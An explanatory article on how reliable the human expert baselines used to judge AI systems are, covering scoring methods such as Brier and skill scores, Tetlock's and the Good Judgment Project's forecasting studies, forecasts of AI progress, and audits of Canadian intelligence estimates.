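# How reliable are the human experts that AI judgment is compared with?

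## Human baselines and how judgment is scored

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task as an AI system. Claims that the system matches or beats experts rely on this comparison. How much such a claim means depends on how good those people are at the task, and on how the researchers chose and tested them. For decades, psychologists, physicians and researchers who study intelligence work have checked expert judgment against what later happened, and they have found that its accuracy varies a good deal by field and by kind of expert.

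A Stanford Law School news release makes a typical claim in its headline, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. In the study it describes, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had professors and two AI systems answer questions that a first-year contracts student might ask in office hours. A reader needs to know several things to interpret the headline.

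- Which experts? Professors who taught contracts from one particular casebook. Those who took part came more often from the fourteen top-ranked US law schools than the whole pool did (38% against 22%), and nearly all had tenure.
- How many? Sixteen, out of sixty invited.
- Under what conditions? Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, aiming to spend three minutes or less on each and doing no research. The AI systems had instructions to keep to the length of a typical human answer, and one of them could draw on the casebook.
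- Scored against what? The professors' own preferences. They read pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them and picked the one they would rather give a student. Nobody graded the answers for correctness.
- Summarised how? By an average. The AI answers won 75.33% of their contests with human ones. Individual professors won anything from 2.96% to 51.15% of theirs, so the best of them roughly tied with the machines.

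The paper's title is therefore more precise than the headline. Sixteen professors wrote answers quickly and from memory, and their colleagues preferred the AI's answers about three times in four. This result matters because a student who stops by a professor's office gets much the same kind of quick answer. The experiment doesn't show whether professors would also lose if they had an hour and a library.

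In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models. It asks developers who use a human baseline to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and their scores with a margin of error. Developers should also report any important difference between the test the participants took and the one the AI took. Few claims comparing AI with experts include this much detail about the people involved. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that "expert" can mean many things, some of them irrelevant to the threat in question.

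### Four meanings of "expert"

Some baselines do not involve experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. The score would be the percentage of that sample the AI outperforms. This is a sensible baseline for general mental abilities, but not for reading an electrocardiogram, which most educated adults have never tried to do.

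When researchers do describe their human baseline as expert, they may mean any of four things. The first is the typical practitioner, who does the job for a living and is recruited with little selection. The second is the credentialed specialist, chosen for a degree, title or seniority, like the law professors. The third is the proven top performer, chosen for a scored record on the task itself. This category includes superforecasters, who were selected for top accuracy in the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, a large research programme on forecasting, or in later contests of the same kind. The fourth is the aggregate of a panel, a single answer computed from several people's answers, often their median.

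Researchers sometimes compare AI with more than one group of people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament held for the study. The canvassers are practitioners, while the tournament winners have proven their skill at the task being tested. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a forecasting benchmark, compares AI systems with the median prediction of 39 superforecasters. An AI that falls short of such a median may still outperform many of the individual forecasters, because combining forecasts tends to cancel individual errors.

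The difference between credentialed and proven experts matters most, because most people assume there is hardly any. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this assumption on 123 specialists in medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science, ecology and related fields, who met in six workshops. After introductions, the participants privately rated themselves and one another, from 0 to 10, on how well each would answer factual questions in their field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed them, and in most cases revised their answers. The ratings generally followed experience and credentials, and self-ratings closely matched peers' ratings, even in groups of near strangers.

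Across the six groups, the correlation between a person's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that people of higher standing tended to be more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant. The groups had only 13 to 25 members each, so the workshops could easily have missed a modest advantage for people of higher standing, and most of the correlations after discussion were negative. But the results show no sign of the strong link between standing and accuracy that the participants expected.

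Credentials can still help predict accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* measured how accurately different groups of people detected maceration, the softening of skin by moisture around a wound. Accuracy ranged from 73.1% for people with short work experience to 85% for those with a relevant formal qualification. Qualification and confidence in one's own diagnoses made a significant difference. Length of experience did not, although it is one of the most common reasons studies call someone an expert.

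### What counts as the right answer

A reference standard is whatever a researcher treats as the right answer when scoring a judgment. One kind is an outcome, a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as an election result, an autopsy finding or an inflation figure. The other is a consensus, the agreed or majority verdict of a group of experts.

In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out that most conditions have no single error-free test, so the consensus of a panel that weighs all the evidence about a patient may be the best standard available. They reviewed 81 studies that relied on such panels. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 29 used just two people. Only 29 of the 81 explained what happened when panel members disagreed, and 67 left out some key part of the method.

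If the experts' verdict defines the right answer, the experts can't be shown to be wrong as a group. Finding their mistakes requires comparing their verdict with a measured outcome, as a recent experiment on web design did. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and measures which version does better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years of running such tests, tried to pick the winners of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their high-confidence calls were right 49.3% of the time. The practitioners shared the same folk wisdom about design and so made the same mistakes, which made them statistically equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. As a result, a majority vote of all fifteen picked only 24 of the 50 winners.

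With only fifty tests, the true accuracy of the majority vote could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. If nobody had known the results and a researcher had used the majority vote as the answer key, the majority would have scored 100% by definition. An AI that could pick every winner would have scored 48%. An AI that had learned the same folk wisdom as the majority would have looked expert.

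Discussion can bring experts into agreement without making them more confident in their answers. In a pilot described in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts assessed eleven written cases of suspected neurodegenerative disease, first alone and then together. Their agreement on the diagnosis rose from 52% to 94%, but their average confidence, initially 85%, did not rise. A reader who saw only the 94% would think the panel more reliable than its own members did.

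Errors in the answer key also narrow the differences between scores. If the panel's key for a yes-or-no task is wrong in 30% of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the people and systems under test, a perfect judge scores 70%, a judge who is right 80% of the time scores 62%, and a coin toss scores 50%. The gap between a perfect judge and a coin toss falls from 50 points to 20, and in a small test chance can reverse the ranking. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses probability theory, simulations and six real datasets to argue more generally that a weak system can appear to equal an expert where experts disagree about the answers. It advises against basing conclusions about quality on an overall score below 80% in a yes-or-no task, and recommends reporting results separately for cases on which the experts agreed and cases on which they split.

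Some standards combine human judgment with actual outcomes. Many of the questions in *ForecastBench* come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and until the outcome is known, Karger and colleagues score forecasts against the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. If the crowd is at 60%, a forecaster who says 90% loses points for the difference, even though that forecast will score much better than the crowd's if the event happens. Only the final score can show that a forecaster knew better than the crowd, because the provisional score rewards agreement with it.

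The law professors' preferences are a consensus too. Salinas and colleagues found that the professors agreed with each other more than a shared liking for AI answers would explain, and they take this as evidence of a common professional standard. Consensus may be the best standard available for policy questions, which no outcome will ever settle, but it is weaker for questions about what a case held, because those answers could have been checked.

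### Scoring a probability

Many expert judgments are not a plain yes or no but a degree of confidence, and the usual measure of these is the Brier score. For each event, take the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, and average over all N events:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some studies add the squared gaps for the event happening and for it not happening, which doubles every figure.) Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f equals p.

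A Brier score means little alone, because some events are easier to predict than others. The skill score compares it with the score of a reference forecast:

Skill score = 1 − (expert's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

A perfect expert scores 1, an expert no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. The most common reference is the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen, because anyone can quote it without expertise. A market price is a harder reference to beat.

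Suppose that eight of ten events happen. One expert says 80% every time. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.04 for each of the eight events that happen and 0.64 for each of the two that do not, so the average is 0.16. A second expert says 95% for the eight that happen and 30% for the two that do not. The squared gaps are then 0.0025 and 0.09, and the average is 0.02. The base rate forecast is the same as the first expert's, 80% every time, so it also scores 0.16. The first expert's skill score is therefore 0, and the second's is 1 − 0.02/0.16, or 0.875.

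Both experts deserve a closer look, because the first has a virtue that the second lacks. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, and the expert who always says 80% is perfectly calibrated: exactly 80% of those events happened. The other expert is slightly off, since the events given 95% all happened and the events given 30% never did. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. The constant forecaster has none. The Brier score takes account of both through an exact identity:

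Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Forecasts with the same stated probability form a group. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the weighted average of the squared gap between that share and the overall base rate, b. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the events.

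| | Always says 80% | Says 95% for the eight, 30% for the two |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.02 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Skill score over the base rate | 0 | 0.875 |

An expert praised for good calibration may therefore just know the base rate. The skill score also depends on the choice of reference. The 80% base rate in this example is known only afterwards. If similar events had happened 60% of the time in the past, a forecaster relying on that history would have scored 0.20, and the expert who always says 80% would have a skill score of 0.2 for the same forecasts.

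Chance also has a large effect on real calibration figures. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found 15 events to which a set of published analyses had in effect given a 60% probability. With perfect calibration, nine would have occurred, and seven did. With so few events, chance alone commonly produces a difference of two.

Errors in judgment can also be divided into bias and noise. Bias is an average error in one direction, as when a doctor overestimates the risk for patient after patient. Noise is variation between judgments of the same case that should be identical, whether they come from two doctors or from one doctor on two mornings. Suppose events have an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 90% has a bias of 0.1 and an expected Brier score of 0.17, where the best possible is 0.16. A forecaster who says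 70% half the time and 90% the other half, for reasons unrelated to the case, has no bias but the same expected score. Averaging several noisy forecasts brings them closer to 80%, but averaging forecasts that share a bias does not remove it, which is why the fifteen web practitioners gained nothing from a vote.

### How researchers measure expert accuracy

Asking experts to review their own past work is the simplest way to score their judgment, but also the least trustworthy. According to Lehner and colleagues, people look for evidence that their methods succeeded and remember their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. If a forecast used a phrase such as "might happen", they can also claim success whatever the outcome. Better methods don't rely on experts to score themselves.

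In a forecasting study, people give a probability before an event, and researchers later compare it with the outcome. This measures calibration, discrimination and skill directly. It requires questions with a clear answer and a date, such as whether core inflation will exceed 3% next month. Much of experts' work, such as explaining why a government acted as it did, does not involve questions of this kind.

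An audit of past documents uses work that experts produced for real clients, but those experts seldom gave numerical probabilities. A 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate, for instance, described outside actors as "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Lehner and colleagues asked five readers to turn the phrase into a probability, and got 80, 85, 75, 85 and 70%. Specialists who had not seen the forecast then judged what had happened. One held that the forecast had been plainly false, and another could not answer. An audit therefore measures a careful reader's interpretation of a document, which may differ from what its writer meant, and it has to leave out claims too vague to check.

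Clinical follow-up compares a diagnosis with the results of an autopsy or biopsy, or with the later course of the illness. It can expose an error that every doctor on the case made. Its weakness is selection bias, because patients who die and are autopsied, or who return to the same hospital, are not representative of all the patients who originally came in.

Only head-to-head experiments, which give people and AI systems the same cases, produce a human baseline in the strict sense. Their results hold for the time, tools, information, incentives and teamwork that each side had. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited expert persuaders, who lost to the AI even when they had chosen their issues, done research in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. After coaching, they matched the AI, but only when it was limited to human speed and message length. The first result is the one a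 campaign would want when deciding between canvassers and software, while the second helps answer whether the AI argues better, message for message.

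## Forecasts by political experts, economists and tournament forecasters

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts on politics and economics to assign probabilities to future events. He continued for almost two decades and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts did slightly better than chance but worse than some very simple rules. People who cite the book often wrongly say that the experts did worse than chance.

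### How Tetlock tested the experts

The 284 participants were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting, as Gardner and Tetlock explain in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). They typically had a doctorate and about twelve years of experience. Together they gave 82,361 probability estimates, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Tetlock's later summaries give a lower count, 28,000 or 29,000 predictions, because most questions called for three probabilities at once.

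The three options were usually no change, more of something, or less of it. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a detailed review of the book, gives two examples: whether the government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Experts rated each option from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Most questions were about outcomes one to five years ahead, and experts answered some in their own field and some outside it.

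Many experts whose forecasts failed said that the event had almost happened or would still happen, but under this format neither explanation changed their scores. Tetlock scored everyone on calibration and discrimination, and compared the experts with several other sources of forecasts.

| Rival | How the average expert did |
|---|---|
| Equal odds on all three options | Slightly better |
| Simple rules that predict more of the same | Slightly worse |
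| Formal statistical models | Much worse |
| Experts from other fields | About the same |
| Undergraduates at Berkeley | Much better |

The statistical models, which predicted a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, beat every group of humans. The experts did better against simple extrapolation. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that they beat or tied some of the simpler rules.

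The tie between specialists and experts from other fields is the biggest problem for choosing a human baseline by job title. Knowledge still matters, since the outsiders were also sophisticated professionals and the students did far worse. But more knowledge added almost nothing beyond a certain point, which Gardner and Tetlock put at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. They called some events impossible or nearly so, and 15% of those happened. Overconfidence worsens a forecaster's Brier score. Someone who says 90% about events that have a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% to everything. Saying 70% would have given a better expected score of 0.21.

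Accuracy varied widely among the experts, whom Tetlock sorted by how they thought, using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything, while "foxes" drew on many small ideas and doubted all of them. Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. When events went against them, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount prescribed by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. As a group, hedgehogs did worse than they would have by giving every option equal odds. Political ideology and access to classified information made no such difference.

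Yet the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. Hedgehogs made extreme errors in different directions, which largely cancelled out, so their average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. A panel of poor forecasters can therefore be a respectable baseline if their errors differ.

Experts' forecasts also depended on how Tetlock put the question. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he asked experts about the break-up of Canada. When he asked simply whether it would happen, they gave probabilities that added up to 1, as they should. When he split the possible futures into detailed scenarios, an exercise meant to open their minds, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes, who found it easy to imagine how each scenario might come about. After the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1 again, the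 foxes' forecasts were no longer better than the hedgehogs'.

### The dart-throwing chimp

The forecaster who gives every option equal odds became widely known as a dart-throwing chimp. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman writes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the experts "produce poorer predictions than dart-throwing monkeys", in a passage quoted by The New Atlantis. Louis Menand had made much the same comparison in a review for *The New Yorker*. Tetlock and his co-authors have since rejected this reading.

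The mistake comes from looking at only one of the two scores. According to the passage of Menand's review that Isegoria reproduces, the experts did worse than equal odds "on the first scale". Another extract in *Experts make bad predictions* (2006) shows that this scale was calibration. The chimp gives each of three options a one-third chance, and exactly one of them must happen, so exactly a third of its predictions always come true. Its calibration is therefore perfect, and a human forecaster can at best match it.

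Random guessing has a discrimination score of zero. The experts scored somewhat higher, which gave them a small lead overall, but that lead was poor for people with a doctorate and twelve years of work experience.

The politician Michael Gove used this retelling during the campaign over Britain's membership of the European Union, when he cited Tetlock's book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving. But in Tetlock's one comparison of experts with laypeople, Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts and worse than the dart-throwing chimp.

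The economist Bryan Caplan makes a more serious objection in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, on the blog Bet On It. He argues that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. Tetlock left out what he called "dumb questions", on which any expert would have been right. He also divided the possible answers into sensible ranges, so a random guess could never be as absurd as predicting that the economy would grow by a million per cent. In an earlier post for Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, which is not evidence about the core findings of their fields.

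Caplan is right about the comparison with chance. With more easy questions, the experts would have beaten chance by much more, so the finding that they were "barely better than chance" reflects the choice of questions as much as the experts' ability. His objection does less to explain why they lost to extrapolation. A rule that predicts more of the same would also get the easy questions right, so adding them would have raised both scores.

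The experts in Tetlock's study might also have tried harder and done better if more had been at stake. They were answering a questionnaire, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study had no public winners or losers, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. Volunteers also don't represent the experts whom the public hears most. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, explain that a famous pundit would stay away because everyone expects the pundit to win, so the best possible result is to confirm what people already believe.

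### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked small groups of forecasters to look up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022. Forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers chose moderately difficult cases, leaving out countries that were very unlikely to build a bomb, such as Iceland.

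Forecasters counted as specialists if they had spent much of their career on the subject or, in 1997, had written about it. The table gives each group's average Brier score over the three horizons. The skill scores, calculated here from the published figures, use the actual base rate as the reference, and no forecaster could have known that rate in advance.

| | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, others | Skill score, specialists | Skill score, others |
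|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Expertise helped a good deal in forecasts about nuclear weapons. Specialists were better at telling which countries would go nuclear and which would not. When they put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders, where the small difference in the table could easily be due to chance.

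One plausible reason is that a bomb programme takes years and leaves traces that a specialist can recognise, while a border may move because of a war that nobody has planned yet. The data are too limited to show whether this is right. Only thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country, using a scale so coarse that 65% of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on what fifteen people thought about three countries. That advantage is still enough to refute the claim that long-range political forecasting is impossible, the only claim Tetlock and his co-authors set out to test.

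The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war over 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation put it at 11% and the others at 18%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better). With events this rare, forecasters' rankings depend on whether the event happens to occur, and complacent forecasters may score well.

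### Economists and lawyers

Economists publish forecasts on a regular schedule, which makes their record easier to check than that of most experts. That record is weakest at turning points. Gardner and Tetlock write of economists' "nearly perfect failure to predict recessions". An, Jalles and Loungani compared growth forecasts with outcomes in dozens of countries and found that forecasters lowered their estimates too little and too late when a recession was coming. Since most years are not recession years, a forecaster who always expects growth will usually be right. Average accuracy can therefore look respectable even when the forecasts fail in recessions, which is when people need them most.

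Economists share the political experts' overconfidence. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running quarterly US survey, they estimate how likely it is that growth or inflation will fall within various ranges. Outcomes fall within the ranges they favour less often than their probabilities imply.

In a study by Ruger and colleagues, a simple statistical model also predicted US Supreme Court decisions better than legal experts did. The model used only a handful of general features of each case and none of the legal arguments. This was a fairer test than many of Tetlock's, because the questions were central to the experts' profession and the court's rulings gave a clear answer within months.

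### What the Good Judgment Project changed

After measuring how well experts forecast when left to themselves, Tetlock studied how good forecasters can become. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The questions covered topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

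Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years of the tournament in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The group recruited forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Forecasters needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. They were mostly American, 83% were men, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. Although they were not a random sample of the public, the project did not choose them for knowledge of any country or subject.

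More than 2,200 people started the first year. The researchers assigned them at random to different kinds of training and ways of working. Some had no training, while others took a module of about 45 minutes on either imagining scenarios or reasoning with probabilities. The probability module taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, some discussed the questions online in teams, and some traded in a prediction market.

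At the end of the first year, the project took the five most accurate people from each of its twelve groups, about the top 2%. These sixty, the first superforecasters, spent the second year in five teams of twelve. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average, as they should have if luck had put them at the top, and they beat every other group by a wide margin.

The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The published scores use a scale from 0 to 2, so they are halved here to match the scale used above. This conversion is exact for yes-or-no questions, which most of these were.

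| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, probability training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training and teamwork both improved forecasts. The researchers assigned people at random, so the benefit can't be explained by keener people choosing to train or join a team. The effect of training was modest but remarkable for a 45-minute lesson, and it lasted for months. The effect was less clear among people in teams. Trained teams did no better than untrained ones in the first and last weeks, although some "untrained" forecasters had taken the scenario module the year before, which would have narrowed the gap.

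The timing of a forecast made at least as much difference to its accuracy. Forecasters could update their answers until a question closed, and every group became much more accurate as news came in. Superforecasters in the first week were about as accurate as untrained people working alone in the last week. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the forecast was made.

The experiment did not assign superforecasters at random, so it can't separate the effects of their talent, their strong teammates and their flattering title. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues ask how well superforecasters would have done without the label, and how well ordinary forecasters would have done with an encouraging one. Superforecasters used in a benchmark have a proven record, but they may not be working under the conditions in which they earned it.

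Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues attribute gains of roughly 10% each to better recruitment, training, and collaboration through teams or markets, and a further 35% over a plain average to better statistical methods of combining forecasts. One of these methods pushes the average towards 0% or 100%. Suppose several people say 70%, each for a different reason. Someone who knew all their reasons would be more confident than any of them, so the combined forecast should be higher than 70%. The method converts the probabilities to odds, averages the logarithms of the odds and multiplies the result by a constant. A constant of 2 squares the odds, so 7 to 3 (70%) becomes 49 to 9 (about 84%).

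The Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts beat the average of untrained people working alone by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The report also repeats the claim that they beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Because these results are for combined forecasts, they don't show that any one superforecaster would have won by as much.

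Calibration improved as well. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years and found average overconfidence of only 3%. Among people who had both training and a team, it was 1%. Tetlock's earlier experts were about 20 points too high when they said 90%. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the contrast is large. Moore and colleagues suggest it arose because the earlier experts lacked practice, training in the use of probabilities, rewards for accuracy and prompt feedback. Experts' overconfidence seems to owe a good deal to the conditions in which they usually work.

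The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so its results concern short-term forecasting. Superforecasters predicted events 400 days ahead about as accurately as other participants predicted events 80 days ahead, Tetlock told a class reported by Edge (2015). On his earlier questions about the world five years ahead, hardly anyone did much better than chance, and those who did were no more accurate than simple extrapolation. The nuclear specialists are an exception, though their subject changes slowly, and nobody knows how many other such exceptions there are.

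### Superforecasters and specialists on the same questions

Unlike these studies, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters with specialists directly. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and experts in artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field had nearly identical accuracy.

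Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This looks similar to what *Expert Political Judgment* found twenty years earlier, despite better forecasters and better incentives.

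The institute attributes the simple rules' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Human judgment might have compared better with the rules on a different set of questions. Caplan made the same complaint about comparisons with chance, and here it also applies to comparisons with extrapolation.

The two groups also made different mistakes, despite their equal scores. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

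| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did in both hydrogen and AI. This made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Anyone choosing between the two groups would want to know whether the field was about to speed up, which can't be determined from either group's overall score.

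The correlations between participants' accuracy on questions up to 2025 and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. Good short-term forecasters may still be better judges of the long term, but their record so far does little to show whose long-term forecasts are right.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Forecasters have continued to misjudge AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous two years with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

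Several of the forecasts come from a standing panel on AI run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI scored 53% a year before the deadline. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three hours, and AI reached that level in April.

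Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. The surveyed researchers were experts in building AI systems, but probably few had any practice in forecasting what the systems would do.

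Todd is scoring a contest in which he also took part, and some of the predictions he compares were never formal forecasts. Still, it is hard to dispute that forecasters underestimated AI progress, since so many of the thresholds were reached months or years earlier than predicted. The number of misses is less informative than it looks, because test scores, revenue and mathematical discoveries all depend on the same underlying progress, and a forecaster who misjudged that progress would be wrong about all of them. Todd blames his own early errors largely on one such misjudgment. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Extending the recent trend would again have been more accurate than the forecasts people made after more thought.

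Forecasters did better at predicting AI's effect on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

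## Intelligence estimates and pundit statements graded after the fact

Tetlock's experts and the tournament forecasters answered questions that researchers had written for them. Audits of past documents and broadcasts instead score forecasts that intelligence analysts and pundits made in their ordinary work, when they had their usual sources and their reputations were at stake.

Few intelligence agencies grade their own estimates after the fact. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community does not systematically check the accuracy of its estimates. The largest audits come from Canada, where government analysts scored much better than the experts in Tetlock's study.

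### How an audit works

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) is a four-step audit of reports that fifteen Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Alan Barnes directed the analysts' division, and David Mandel is a behavioural scientist who studies judgment.

1. Extract the forecasts. The analysts classed each judgment in a report as a forecast, a conditional forecast ("if X happens, then Y is likely") or an explanation of past or current events, and their manager had the final say. Only unconditional forecasts counted, and a forecast that appeared twice counted once.
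2. Turn the words into numbers. The division had a list of approved terms with fixed meanings, so that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. An internal version of each report gave the number beside the forecast.
3. Decide what happened. Two specialists from outside the division judged the outcomes. As a check, both of them judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90%.
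4. Score the probabilities against the outcomes, using the Brier score and its components.

Statements drop out along the way.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the final analysis | 1,514 |

The published results describe about two thirds of the unconditional forecasts. Most of the others were left out because the analyst had used a word such as "could" or "might", which has no agreed probability, or had described the event too loosely for anyone to say whether it happened. Leaving these out probably makes the analysts look more accurate than they were, since people tend to be vague when they are unsure.

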